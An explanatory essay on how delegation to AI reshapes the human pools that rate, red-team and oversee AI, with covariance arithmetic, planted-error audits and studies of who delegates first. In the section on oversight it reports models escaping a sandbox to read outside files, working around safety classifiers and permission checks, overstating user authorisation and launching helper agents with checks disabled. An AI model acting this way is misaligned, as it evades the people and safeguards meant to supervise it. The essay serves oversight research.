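# How delegation to AI changes which humans remain to give feedback and oversight

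## The people who give feedback to AI and oversee it

Companies that build AI systems depend on people to compare a model's answers and mark the better one, to attack the model to find out how it fails, and to watch it at work and stop it when it goes wrong. Many of these people now use AI in their own jobs. Delegation means handing a task, or the checking of a task, to an AI system, and it can change who remains to supply human judgement. Those who remain may be more or less careful than those who left.

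Suppose two programmers at one firm use the same coding assistant, which sometimes shows them two versions of a function to choose between. One programmer runs both versions and picks the one that handles an empty list. Her colleague is in a hurry and picks whichever looks tidier. Then she starts giving whole tasks to an agent, a model that carries out many steps on its own, and reads only the finished change. She no longer sees pairs of functions to rate, while her colleague keeps rating them. The ratings that reach the assistant's developer are now less careful on average because hers have stopped, even though neither programmer has become a worse judge of code.

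If the hurried programmer had been the first to hand his work to AI, instead of his colleague, the remaining ratings would have been better than before. The mechanism doesn't determine which case is more common. That delegation makes human feedback less careful is a hypothesis, and testing it requires finding out who delegates.

The pool is the people who supply ratings, red-teaming or supervision at a given time. The target population is the people whose judgement the pool ought to supply or represent. Care is how reliably a person notices errors, which an auditor can measure by planting known errors in the work and recording the share the person catches. If a programmer who is more careful than average stops rating, the pool's average care falls through a composition effect, meaning that the pool's membership has changed but each person is as careful as before. If she keeps rating but starts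 to skim, the average falls through a within-person effect. The average alone doesn't show which effect occurred, but the remedies differ, because recruiting more careful people can replace her if she leaves but doesn't stop her from skimming if she stays.

### How human judgement reaches a model or a decision

Rating feeds training. People give their verdicts as selections, rankings or scores, or as a mixture of these, as *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes. Records of which of several outputs people judged better make up preference data. The usual path from there to a finished model has four steps:

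1. The model writes two or more answers to the same request.
2. People rank the answers.
3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings.
4. The first model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the first model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, describes this process for InstructGPT, a model that Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained in 2022. About 40 people, most of them English speakers, supplied the human judgements that changed how the model answered everyone. The raters preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, although it had 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and GPT-3 had 175 billion. For the largest models in that work, the reinforcement learning stage (step 4) took less than 2% of the computation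 used in GPT-3's original training.

The make-up of the pool matters because of that leverage. In step 4, the reward model scores answers that no rater has seen. If the raters tended to choose the tidier answer, the reward model learns to give tidier answers higher scores from then on. A newer method, direct preference optimization, adjusts the trained model directly from the preference pairs, without a reward model. As Türkoğlu points out, it still needs a preferred and a rejected answer for every training request, so a careless choice still affects the model, and does so more directly.

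Sincere raters can also reward the wrong thing. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, that could leave users with false beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. Users who sent feedback on these conversations gave a thumbs-up at a higher rate than the baseline. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes scored the riskier responses higher.

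How carefully raters work is often unknown. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of the major papers on training AI with human feedback, most of which did not report in their methods sections how often raters agreed. Agreement is only a rough sign of care, since hurried raters can agree on the tidier answer, but without that figure readers have almost no evidence of how careful the raters were.

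Red-teaming is the deliberate search for harmful or faulty behaviour before others find it. It works mainly by informing decisions about what to fix and whether to release a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. It describes an outside tester who saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed test environment, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity and published it. The company also uses outside evaluators' findings when it assesses risk and makes launch decisions.

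How carefully red-teamers work affects the testing of later models too. OpenAI tests each new model against jailbreaks (requests that get past a model's safeguards) found in earlier rounds of testing. An attack that a careless tester overlooks is never added to these tests, and nobody will notice the gap by reading the scores.

Oversight means watching an AI system in use, checking its decisions one at a time, and stopping or correcting it where needed. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide for developers, includes advice for people who allow or refuse the steps an agent proposes as it works. The errors these people have to catch can be very rare. During internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases, together with a few in which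 the model launched helper agents with permission checks disabled, made up less than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored. When errors are this rare, a supervisor who approves everything can look the same as an attentive one for months.

### Five routes by which delegation changes the human input

The careful programmer stopped rating because her way of working had changed. The pool of raters can also change in other ways, some of which a manager would notice sooner than others.

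- **People leave.** A rater finds that AI makes her better-paid work faster and gives up rating altogether. The headcount falls, which makes this the easiest route to see.
- **People stay but withhold some tasks.** A programmer goes on rating short snippets and sends the difficult database changes to an agent. The headcount holds, but on the hard cases the developer now hears from other people or from nobody.
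- **People stay and pass the work to AI.** This is hidden delegation if they do not disclose it. The rating arrives under a person's name and an AI made it. In a survey by Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from online workers reported seeing AI-generated ones.
- **People move to tools that never ask for feedback.** An agent that works overnight and delivers a finished change may offer no moment at which to compare two answers. The user has not refused to give an opinion; the occasion for one has gone.
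- **People stay and lose practice.** A reviewer who has let AI do the first check for a year may be slower to spot an error on her own.

Losing a skill is often harmless. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. In their view, the loss disempowers a person only if the skill was essential to seeing the world accurately, judging by their own values or acting on those values. A similar test suits a pool of raters or supervisors. A reviewer who has forgotten a programming language's syntax may still review code well, but one who can no longer tell a sound test from an empty one lacks a skill the job requires.

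Departures and changes of tool produce composition effects. Withholding also produces a composition effect when hard tasks are considered separately, because a different set of people judges those tasks, although each person judges as well as before. Lost practice and hidden delegation are within-person effects, because the same people stay on the list while the work done under their names changes. An auditor who only counts people will catch departures but can miss the other changes.

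### Why the remaining answers can mislead

Suppose a headteacher wants to know whether parents have time to help with homework, so she asks those who come to an evening meeting. Most of them do, but parents who work evenings aren't there, and three more evening meetings would miss them too. This is selection bias, which occurs when whatever determines who gets into the sample is related to what is being measured. A larger sample reduces random error but does not reduce selection bias.

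Feedback buttons have the same weakness. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a disclosure under European Union rules, says that users' chats and coding sessions may enter training if the user sends feedback or otherwise allows it. These users select themselves, which does not by itself make their judgement worse than other people's. If careful and careless users are equally likely to start and to stop giving feedback, a shrinking pool stays just as careful on average, and its feedback only becomes noisier. Bias appears when careful users are more or less likely than others to take part, and its direction depends on whether they are likelier to stop or to stay.

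Sharma and colleagues found that the share of potentially disempowering conversations in the feedback Claude users submitted rose between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. They could not say why. Claude may have changed, people may have come to trust AI more, or different people may have begun to send feedback. Records of the conversations alone cannot separate these explanations. Researchers would also have to follow the same users over time or know who had stopped submitting feedback.

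Surveys about AI-written answers can also contain them. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, nine respondents said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the questionnaire. Of the 401 people who opened it, 162 completed it. Researchers who had found AI-written answers in their own data may have been more willing to finish, which would raise the reported share of researchers affected, while undetected cases would lower it.

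### Carefulness, expertise, experience and enthusiasm

A study of whether careful people delegate to AI earlier would ideally measure how careful people are and then track who delegates first. This takes effort, so researchers often record something easier, such as job title, years of AI use, or opinion of AI. A person can have any of these without the others, and without being careful.

Carefulness is the habit of checking and the resulting reliability. Expertise is knowledge of the subject. A cardiologist at the end of a night shift may approve a summary with the wrong dose in it, although she would recognise the mistake at once if she looked, while a careful student with a reference book may catch it. Experience with AI is how much practice someone has had with these systems. Users can learn from it where models usually go wrong, but after a long run of good answers they can also get used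 to not checking. Enthusiasm is how much someone likes AI or expects from it. An enthusiast may delegate a great deal and still check all of it.

Substituting one property for another can misstate a finding. If senior programmers use agents more than juniors do, then seniority is associated with delegation in that group. Whether carefulness is also associated with delegation depends on how many planted errors the seniors and juniors catch, which a survey of job titles cannot measure.

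Velutharambath and colleagues found that 60% of researchers with more than five years of crowdsourcing experience had noticed AI-written answers, compared with 44% of all researchers with crowdsourcing experience. They take this as a sign that less experienced researchers miss some cases. That may be right, but the more experienced researchers have probably run more studies and so had more chances to encounter AI-written answers, even if they are no better at recognizing them.

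Expertise does not guarantee better ratings either. The same paper cites a 2008 study by Rion Snow and colleagues, which found that the combined judgements of non-experts could match expert quality on several language tasks. Combining judgements works because different people rarely make the same mistake, but it does not protect against a fault that most of the group shares, such as haste.

### Which human roles remain in late 2026

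People still do all three kinds of work at the leading laboratories, but AI now does part of each. Anthropic hires workers through outside platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Google (2026) lists "human-preference data" among the material for the later stages of Gemini's training. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the company's work with experienced professionals to create examples of real office work, which is one sign of a move towards paid experts. OpenAI may also train on individuals' use of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, unless they opt out.

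AI feedback has replaced human feedback most in judgements about harm. *Claude's Constitution* describes Anthropic's original method, in which people wrote a list of principles and a model used them to choose the least harmful of several answers. The trained model received no human data on harmlessness. By January 2026, when Anthropic published *Claude's new constitution*, it was using Claude to produce example conversations, responses and rankings of possible responses for training later versions. OpenAI also uses its earlier GPT models to generate training data. Where AI does this work, people exercise their judgement earlier in the process, by writing the principles and deciding whether the results are good enough.

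Both humans and automated systems do red-teaming. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI combined internal and external jailbreak testing with automated attackers, and its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* includes results on difficult requests from real use and human red-teamers. Routine measurement has shifted further towards automation. The development-stage safety scores in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* model card come from automated evaluations, not human evaluation or red-teaming. For a larger model, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers independent outside testing on weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation.

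Automated systems and human reviewers also share oversight after release. In its *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026), Google describes using both together to look for misuse, and says that it actively asks users for feedback. The reviewers are employees or contractors whom Google can train and test. Users come and go as they like, so a change in who gives feedback is much harder to notice among them.

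Anthropic lists preference data for Claude Opus 5 without separating people's preferences from a model's, and neither its summary nor OpenAI's gives the number of raters, so the summaries don't show how much of the feedback comes from people. Researchers are meanwhile trying to reduce human annotation. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), for example, presents a more efficient method for collecting preference data, but warns that the method may amplify the biases of annotators or AI judges. If a developer cuts its raters from a thousand to a hundred, each careless rater supplies ten times as large a share of the human judgements.

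## How to calculate what departures do to a group's care

Simple arithmetic shows how far departures change a pool's average care. Before doing it, an auditor has to decide what the pool is for.

### Accurate judgements or representative ones

A developer checking whether a function handles an empty list wants the right answer and should prefer whoever gets it right most often. But a developer asking whether a reply sounds condescending wants to know how users will take it. Exceptionally meticulous readers may be a poor guide to that, so the pool should resemble the target population, including people in a hurry.

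The choice of target can change the result of an audit. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had a group of AI agents and 12 people with teaching experience score the same 12 teaching videos on a five-point scale. The AI scores differed by an average of 0.55 points from one researcher's considered verdict and 0.85 points from the consensus of the 12 experts. Part of the gap between these two figures probably arose because the researcher had read the AI's comments before deciding.

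A consensus can also be wrong. One video on cell division placed DNA copying in the wrong phase, and all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct. A pool that perfectly represented such teachers would have passed the mistake. Some scores, though, had no single right value. In a separate test with 32 videos, non-expert raters scored the vocabulary 0.57 points higher on average when they imagined the viewer as a first-year university student rather than a middle-school pupil.

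The same arithmetic shows how much departures shift a group's average, whether the target is accuracy or representation. For accuracy, the quantity averaged is care, and for representation it is an opinion or trait, such as a preference for short answers.

### The covariance rule

Let c be a person's care and r her retention rate, here the chance that she is still in the pool at the end of the period. E[c] and E[r] are the averages of these over everyone in the original pool. The average care of those who stay follows in three steps:

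1. Each person counts among the stayers in proportion to r, so the stayers' average care is E[cr]/E[r].
2. The covariance of c and r, which measures how far they rise and fall together, is defined as Cov(c, r) = E[cr] − E[c]E[r]. Therefore E[cr] = E[c]E[r] + Cov(c, r).
3. Dividing by E[r] gives the rule:

**Average care among those who stay = E[c] + Cov(c, r)/E[r]**

The covariance is positive if careful people are more likely to stay and negative if they are more likely to leave. It is zero if care and staying are unrelated, so departures change the group's average care only when the two are related. A given covariance changes the average more when the retention rate is low, because it is divided by E[r].

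Survey statisticians use this rule to calculate the bias that arises when some people don't answer. Flygare and Hedlin, in *Empirical Study on the Size of Nonresponse Bias*, credit it to Bethlehem's work of 1988 and 2009. When r is a person's probability of staying, the rule gives a close approximation, because who actually leaves varies by chance. The rule is exact if the auditor waits and records r as 1 for each person who stayed and 0 for each who left.

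Flygare and Hedlin point out that the covariance is hard to estimate because the answers of people who don't respond are missing. But someone who runs a pool of raters can measure everyone's care before anyone leaves, and then needs only a list of who stayed.

### One hundred people, of whom forty leave

Suppose a pool has 50 careful people, who each catch 90% of planted errors, and 50 hurried people, who each catch 60%. The pool's average catch rate is 75%. Then 60% of the careful people and 20% of the hurried people hand their work to AI and leave. That leaves 20 careful and 40 hurried people, whose average catch rate is (20 × 90% + 40 × 60%)/60 = 70%.

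The rule gives the same answer. The average retention rate is 0.6, and the covariance is 0.42 − 0.75 × 0.6 = −0.03. Dividing −0.03 by 0.6 gives −0.05, a fall of five percentage points.

Forty people leave in each of the last three rows below, and the average falls in only one of them.

| Who leaves | Careful and hurried people left | Average care | Errors caught, one faulty item each | Majority of three catches the error |
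|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50 and 50 | 75% | 75 | 84% |
| 40% of each group | 30 and 30 | 75% | 45 | 84% |
| 60% of careful, 20% of hurried | 20 and 40 | 70% | 42 | 78% |
| 20% of careful, 60% of hurried | 40 and 20 | 80% | 48 | 90% |

A five-point fall in average care may be near the most that this much turnover would cause in practice. The covariance is the correlation between care and staying multiplied by the standard deviation of each. In the example, a person's group fixes both her care and her chance of staying, so the correlation is −1, the strongest possible. Real people also leave for other reasons, such as moving house or finding the work dull, which would weaken the correlation. With the same standard deviations and a correlation of −0.2, average care would fall by one point.

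Persuading more people to stay doesn't necessarily help. The US National Academies warn that extraordinary efforts to get answers from reluctant people may increase the bias of some survey estimates. In the example, suppose a small bonus persuades all ten departing hurried people to stay but none of the departing careful ones. Retention rises from 60% to 70%, but average care falls further, to 68.6%.

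### Majority votes and lost capacity

A developer can collect several judgements of each item and take the majority verdict. If three raters judge independently and each has a chance p of catching an error, at least two of them catch it with probability 3p² − 2p³. If departures lower p from 75% to 70%, this probability falls from about 84% to about 78%. Missed errors rise from about 16 in 100 to 22 in 100, an increase of more than a third. Three raters from the depleted pool still catch more errors than one rater from the original pool, but they cost three times as much.

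The formula assumes that raters make their mistakes independently. But the 12 experts who watched the video on cell division would have voted unanimously for the wrong answer. Different reviewers do often find different errors. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. In all seven cases that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake.

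Litvak pooled everything that any system reported, which is a looser rule than a majority vote. If three independent raters each catch 70% of errors, at least one of them catches an error 97% of the time, so most of the fall in care would not show up in the group's catch rate. The looser rule also produces more false alarms. The experts in Dong and colleagues' study rejected 10% of correct AI scores. At that rate, at least one of three independent raters would object to 27% of correct items, while a majority would object to about 3%. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so we don't know how many came with the 93 errors caught.

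Departures also reduce how much work the pool can do. If each person checks one faulty item, the original 100 people catch 75 errors and the remaining 60 catch 42. Sixty people with the old average of 75% would have caught 45, so the smaller headcount accounts for 30 of the 33 lost catches and the lower average accounts for three.

Which loss matters more depends on how the developer uses the pool. A red team is valuable for the number of faults it finds, so the missing 40 people are the main problem. A developer who buys a fixed number of ratings can ask the remaining 60 people to do more. They would catch 70 errors in 100 faulty items, if the extra work doesn't make them hurry. Giving the 20 careful raters half the total weight would bring the weighted average back to 75%, but the group wouldn't catch any more errors.

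### Splitting a change into composition and behaviour

Suppose the extra work does make people hurry, and the 40 hurried people who remain catch only 50% of errors. The average falls to (20 × 90% + 40 × 50%)/60 = 63.3%, a total drop of 11.7 points. The change in membership lowered it from 75% to 70%, a composition effect of 5 points. The change in behaviour then lowered it from 70% to 63.3%, a within-person effect of 6.7 points.

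Oaxaca and Sierminska trace this kind of split to a 1955 paper by the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa on comparing two groups' rates while allowing for differences in their composition. The split depends on the order of the steps. If the auditor changes behaviour first, the original 100 people fall from 75% to 70%, so behaviour accounts for 5 points of the drop and composition for the other 6.7. The figures swap because the people whose work got worse also became a larger share of the pool.

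An auditor who follows individuals over time has a reason to prefer one order. It uses the average for the 60 people who stayed, which the auditor can measure both before the departures (70%) and afterwards (63.3%). The other order requires knowing how well the people who left would be working now if they had stayed, which nobody can observe. If new people have joined in the meantime, the auditor should count their effect separately, as a further change in composition.

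Too much trust in the AI is one possible cause of the within-person effect. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find an error if there is one. If κ is five minutes, a reviewer needs 4.6 minutes per item to catch 60% of errors and 3.5 minutes to catch 50%. If the hurried people in the example spent only about a minute less on each item, that would account for the whole within-person effect.

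In the same model, a reviewer who thinks the AI errs a tenth as often as it does lets through ten times as many errors as a well-informed reviewer, as long as she still does some checking. Lijo tested the idea on an AI reviewer checking figures in short business briefs. When its instructions understated the error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when its instructions gave the true rate. The experiment involved no human reviewers, so it makes the mechanism plausible but doesn't show how large the effect is in people.

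A lower catch rate is sometimes a sensible response to better AI. Lijo considers a case where finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and missing it wastes ten hours. A reviewer who knows the AI's true error rate and minimises total time then lets an error through in about 0.85% of drafts, as long as the AI errs more often than that. By Lijo's formula, if the AI goes from making errors in 10% of its drafts to 2%, the share of errors the reviewer catches falls from 92% to 58%, but the share of drafts that go out with an error doesn't change. An auditor who sees care fall should therefore also estimate how many errors now get through.

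### Measuring care with planted errors

All these calculations need a measure of each person's care. An auditor can get one by mixing planted errors into the ordinary flow of work and counting how many each person catches. She should also count how many correct items each person rejects, because someone who objects to everything would catch every error.

Airports already do this on a large scale. Under a system called threat image projection, which many countries require, software inserts stored X-ray images of guns or explosives into the images of passengers' bags. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, screeners who spot a planted threat learn at once that it was fictitious, and those whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

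Small tests are imprecise. If a pool catches 35 of 50 planted errors, the estimate is 70%, with a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3/50), or about 13 points either way. The true figure could easily be 60% or 80%. Results for one person are even less precise. A rater who catches all 20 of her planted errors may still be missing up to 14% of errors, according to the formula Lijo uses for audits without a failure.

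Detecting the five-point fall in the example takes far more data. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 75% to 70% (80% power), with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, an auditor needs about (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.30)/0.05² judgements in each of two waves, or roughly 1,250 per wave. That means 12 or 13 planted errors per person in a first wave of 100 people, and 21 per person in a second wave of 60.

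The calculation treats every judgement as independent. If the auditor tests only a sample of the pool, she learns less about the whole pool from 20 judgements by one rater than from one judgement by each of 20 raters, so she needs more than 1,250 judgements.

She could save time by filling a short test with errors, but this can overstate everyday care because people search differently when errors are common. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews studies in which people missed more targets when targets appeared in about 2% of images than when they appeared in 50%. At the lower rate, they also raised fewer false alarms and decided faster that nothing was there. But if planted errors make up only 2% of the work, each person must judge about 1,050 items to encounter 21 of them.

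Planting errors may also change the care being measured. The experiments on probe trials examined whether planted targets make people better at finding rare real ones, including real ones that don't look like the planted ones. Such an effect would help in daily work but could distort an audit. Care could seem to improve only because the second wave had a higher proportion of planted errors, so the proportion should be the same in both waves.

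The kind of error planted also matters. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, note that planted threats sometimes look unrealistic, which could make the system less effective. A rater who recognises a planted item by its odd formatting has not shown that she can catch real errors. Litvak did not know how closely the planted errors resembled those in real papers. A test of only inserted mistakes would also not have revealed that all the AI systems failed to notice some omissions.

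Dong and colleagues planted errors for their 12 experts by changing some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong but did not say that they had altered any scores. They then discarded eight of the 34 planted errors as invalid. The experts caught 44% of the remaining 26. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off, so an auditor who plants subtler errors in the second wave will record a fall in care even if care hasn't changed.

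Experts who noticed an error also didn't always act on it. After seeing the AI's scores, the experts revised their own in 21% of cases where the AI score contained a planted error and in 17% of cases where it was correct. If the developer trains on people's final ratings, the auditor should measure whether those ratings are right, as well as whether people noticed the error.

### When automation leaves the experts behind

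In the example, careful people leave first, but automation can also push out the less able. The economists Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, attribute both outcomes to which tasks the machine takes over. Their model assumes that a worker can do every task up to her own level of expertise and none above it, and that she must be able to do every task in her job that machines don't do.

If a machine takes over the simple tasks, the remaining work is harder on average, fewer people qualify, and pay rises. If it takes over the expert tasks, people without that expertise can enter the field, and pay falls. MIT Sloan gives the example of taxi drivers, who once relied on knowing the local streets well.

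Accounting clerks and inventory clerks illustrate the difference. Computers took over much of the routine work of both. Accounting clerks kept the problem-solving, and between 1980 and 2018 their number in the United States fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average real hourly pay rose from about $13 to $18. Inventory clerks lost the pricing and record-keeping but kept the counting and stocking. Over the same period, their number rose from 0.54 million to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from about $14 to $12.

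Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 American occupations. They compared official descriptions of each occupation's tasks from 1977 and 2018, using software that measures similarity of meaning to identify which tasks had been dropped, kept or added. They scored each task's expertise by how rare and specialised the words in its description were. A rise of one standard deviation in an occupation's expertise was associated with a pay increase of about 18%. A rise of a tenth of a standard deviation was associated with a fall in employment of about 5% relative to other occupations, with the number of tasks held constant.

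To get closer to cause and effect, Autor and Thompson then predicted how each occupation's expertise would change if it lost all its routine tasks. The predictions matched later changes in pay, but they matched changes in employment only after the researchers left out four occupations that had shrunk dramatically, including telephone operators. So the evidence about how many people enter or leave an occupation is weaker than the evidence about pay. Autor and Thompson describe their findings as illustrative rather than definitive.

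They also faced a version of the problem of separating changes in who belongs to a group from changes in how its members behave. Pay in an occupation can fall because less expert people enter or because the people already there earn less. Their data suggested that both happened but were not precise enough to separate the two with confidence.

The model applies to paid rating when a company screens the people it hires. If AI compares spelling and layout and leaves people the disputed mathematical proofs, the company must hire people who can follow a proof, and the pool becomes more expert. If AI checks the proofs and people only choose the friendlier answer, almost anyone qualifies, pay is likely to fall, and the mathematicians have a reason to leave. The covariance between expertise and staying is therefore positive in the first case and negative in the second.

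Both changes can occur within one profession. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson expect AI to relieve senior programmers of routine code and leave them with design. They expect it to lower pay for junior programmers, and perhaps to open entry-level jobs to people who know what they want to build but lack deep technical skill, because writing working code is the expert part of a junior programmer's job. These are predictions, since the paper's data end in 2018.

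Other features of rating work don't fit the model well. The model concerns tasks that machines remove from a job, but the programmer stopped rating her coding assistant because AI had taken over tasks in her own programming work. Users who press a feedback button need no qualification and receive no wage. Raters can often skip hard items, while a worker in the model must be able to do every remaining task. The model also treats all qualified workers in an occupation as equally productive, so it can predict how expert a pool of raters will be but not how carefully they will rate.

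In the model, too, a worker who lacks the necessary expertise produces nothing. But a rater who can't follow a proof can still choose between two answers, and unless someone tests her, her choice counts as much in the preference data as a mathematician's.

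## Finding out who hands work to AI first

Departures lower a pool's average care only if careful people are more likely to leave. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found in most of its experiments that people who knew less about AI were more receptive to it. Many people expect the opposite. When 36 executives at a European insurer were asked which customers they would target with AI products, all of them chose customers who knew more about AI. In four wider polls, 64% to 74% of respondents expected people with more knowledge of AI to want to use it more.

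The premise that careful or expert people delegate first could mean that they are the first to try a tool, let it do the largest share of their work, give it the longest tasks, or accept its output most readily. A person who does one of these may not do the others. Researchers have measured all four, mostly among programmers, but none of them followed people until those people stopped rating or supervising. Their results therefore cover only the first half of the mechanism, which is who delegates.

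### Task expertise, from autocompletion to agents

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed manufacturer. The companies gave randomly chosen developers early access to GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested completions for the code a developer was typing. Only Microsoft supplied hire dates and job levels, so the comparison by experience uses data from about 1,500 of the developers.

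By spring 2024, when the data ends, 81.6% of developers with shorter tenure at Microsoft had tried Copilot, compared with 72.1% of those with longer tenure. The figures were 79.2% for junior developers and 74.4% for senior ones. If developers had stopped giving ratings once they tried Copilot, the longer-tenured half would have made up about 60% of the remaining raters.

The trial randomised access to the tool, not experience, so something else about newer staff may explain the gap. Time at Microsoft is also a rough guide to expertise. The dividing line lay between two and four years, and a programmer with 20 years' experience who had just joined counted as new. Early adoption may also reflect who reads email, and Cui and colleagues mention the possibility of "junior developers who still read all incoming emails". Only 8.5% of the developers with access signed up in the first two weeks, and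 two reminders months later raised the figure to 42.5%.

Developers who had completed less work before the trial were quicker to try Copilot, but by the end the more productive developers were slightly ahead in adoption. The less productive group accepted a larger share of Copilot's suggestions, 25.9% against 24.2%. They may have checked the suggestions less strictly, or they may have written simpler code, for which the suggestions were more often right.

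In *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues measured how much code AI wrote, which is a stricter measure of use than whether someone has tried a tool once. They trained a classifier to tell human-written Python functions from AI-written ones. The human examples came mainly from 2018, before capable AI models existed. To produce the AI examples, one model described each human function in English and a second model wrote a new function from the description. Given one function of each kind, the classifier would rate the AI-written one as more likely to be AI-written about 96% of the time.

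Daniotti and colleagues then applied the classifier to 31 million functions that programmers had published on GitHub, a site for sharing code, between 2019 and 2024. In the United States, AI wrote an estimated 41% of the code of people who had just joined the site and 28% of the code of its longest-standing users. This again counts against the premise, although time on GitHub is not the same as programming experience, and the classifier may label AI code as human work if a veteran has rewritten it thoroughly.

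Early-career developers used AI more than experienced developers did. But according to the Complexity Science Hub's summary of the version published in *Science* in 2026, experienced developers became more productive with AI, while early-career developers showed no significant benefit. If people eventually delegate when AI makes them more productive, experienced developers have more reason to increase their use.

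Senior developers may already be handing work to AI agents more readily than junior developers. Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied tens of thousands of users of Cursor, a code editor that offers both autocompletion and an agent. *The productivity impact of coding agents*, Schulz's summary of the results for the company, reports that junior developers were more likely to accept autocompleted code, while senior developers were more likely to accept code from the agent. A developer with 6.6 more years of experience accepted the agent's edits at a rate about 6% higher, so if the average developer accepted 50%, the more experienced one would accept about 53%. RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* adds that the difference persisted after Sarkar controlled for role, sector and seniority.

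This contrast is more convincing than one between the Microsoft trial and a later study of agents, because it compares users of the same product. The contrast doesn't show that the seniors checked less. Schulz suggests that they may give the agent better instructions, feel more confident judging its code, or choose better-defined tasks.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude rated the user's expertise at each session's task on a five-point scale, based on the transcript. In a typical novice session, each instruction led to about five actions, such as reading a file or running a command, and 600 words of output. In a typical expert session, each instruction led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. The gap shrank but remained when Anthropic compared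 sessions with similar work, task value, occupation, month and model.

Experts handed over more work at a time and succeeded more often. A session counted as a verified success if Claude judged that the user had reached the goal and the transcript contained hard evidence, such as passing tests. Novices had verified successes in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher.

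Claude based the expertise rating on how precisely the user gave directions, what she asked Claude to verify, and which of them tended to correct the other. Correcting an AI's mistakes is close to what an auditor means by care, so the rating provides the best available hint that careful users delegate more. But the rating also partly measures delegation, since asking Claude to verify something hands over part of the checking. And the comparison includes only people who already use an agent, so it can't show who started using one first.

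### What longer experience with Claude goes with

For its March 2026 Economic Index, a regular report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) sampled 1 million conversations from both its chat product, Claude.ai, and its API, which other software uses to send requests to the model. The conversations took place during one week in February. Anthropic compared users who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else.

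The longer-standing users were much less likely to give Claude directive instructions, which hand it a task to complete with little further discussion, and more often worked through several versions with it. They were also seven percentage points more likely to use Claude for work, and they brought it tasks that usually require more education. For each additional year since sign-up, the schooling needed to understand a user's prompts rose by almost a year.

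Their conversations also succeeded more often, as judged by Claude from the transcript. The size of the advantage depended on what Anthropic held constant:

- With no controls, it was about five percentage points.
- Within the same narrowly defined task, it was about three points.
- With further controls for model, type of use and country, it was about four points.

Anthropic had suggested a year earlier that experienced, sophisticated users might automate more, but it interprets the new results as evidence against that idea. After months of disappointing one-shot answers, people may learn to go back and forth with the AI.

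The other possible explanation is survivorship bias. Anthropic doesn't see people who signed up a year ago and have since stopped using Claude. If users who like to hand over whole tasks quit more often than users who like to work through drafts, those who remain will give fewer directive instructions even if nobody has learned anything. This is another composition effect, but here the users who leave differ from those who stay in how they delegate, not in how careful they are.

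Anthropic's controls rule out the simplest alternative explanation, that long-time users merely bring easier tasks. The controls can't adjust for the habits of people who have left, which would require records of the same users over time. Anthropic would also have to look across products. To the extent that the comparison rests on chats, a programmer who moves her routine work to an agent and keeps the chat for difficult questions will appear to delegate less than before, even though she delegates more.

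The two Anthropic reports don't contradict each other either, because one concerns time since sign-up and the other concerns expertise at a task. They also use different measures. If a user sets off 12 actions with one instruction and then sends the result back twice for correction, one measure counts it as a large handover and the other as collaboration.

### How a chat service can lose expert judgement anyway

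The March Index also compared February 2026 with November 2025. Coding was moving from the chat product to the API, where workflows are far more likely to be directive and need less human involvement. Since August 2025, the share of computing and mathematical tasks had fallen by 18% on Claude.ai and risen by 14% in the API. From November to February, the schooling needed to write the average chat prompt fell slightly, from 12.2 to 11.9 years, a drop about a third as large as the difference between users who signed up a year apart.

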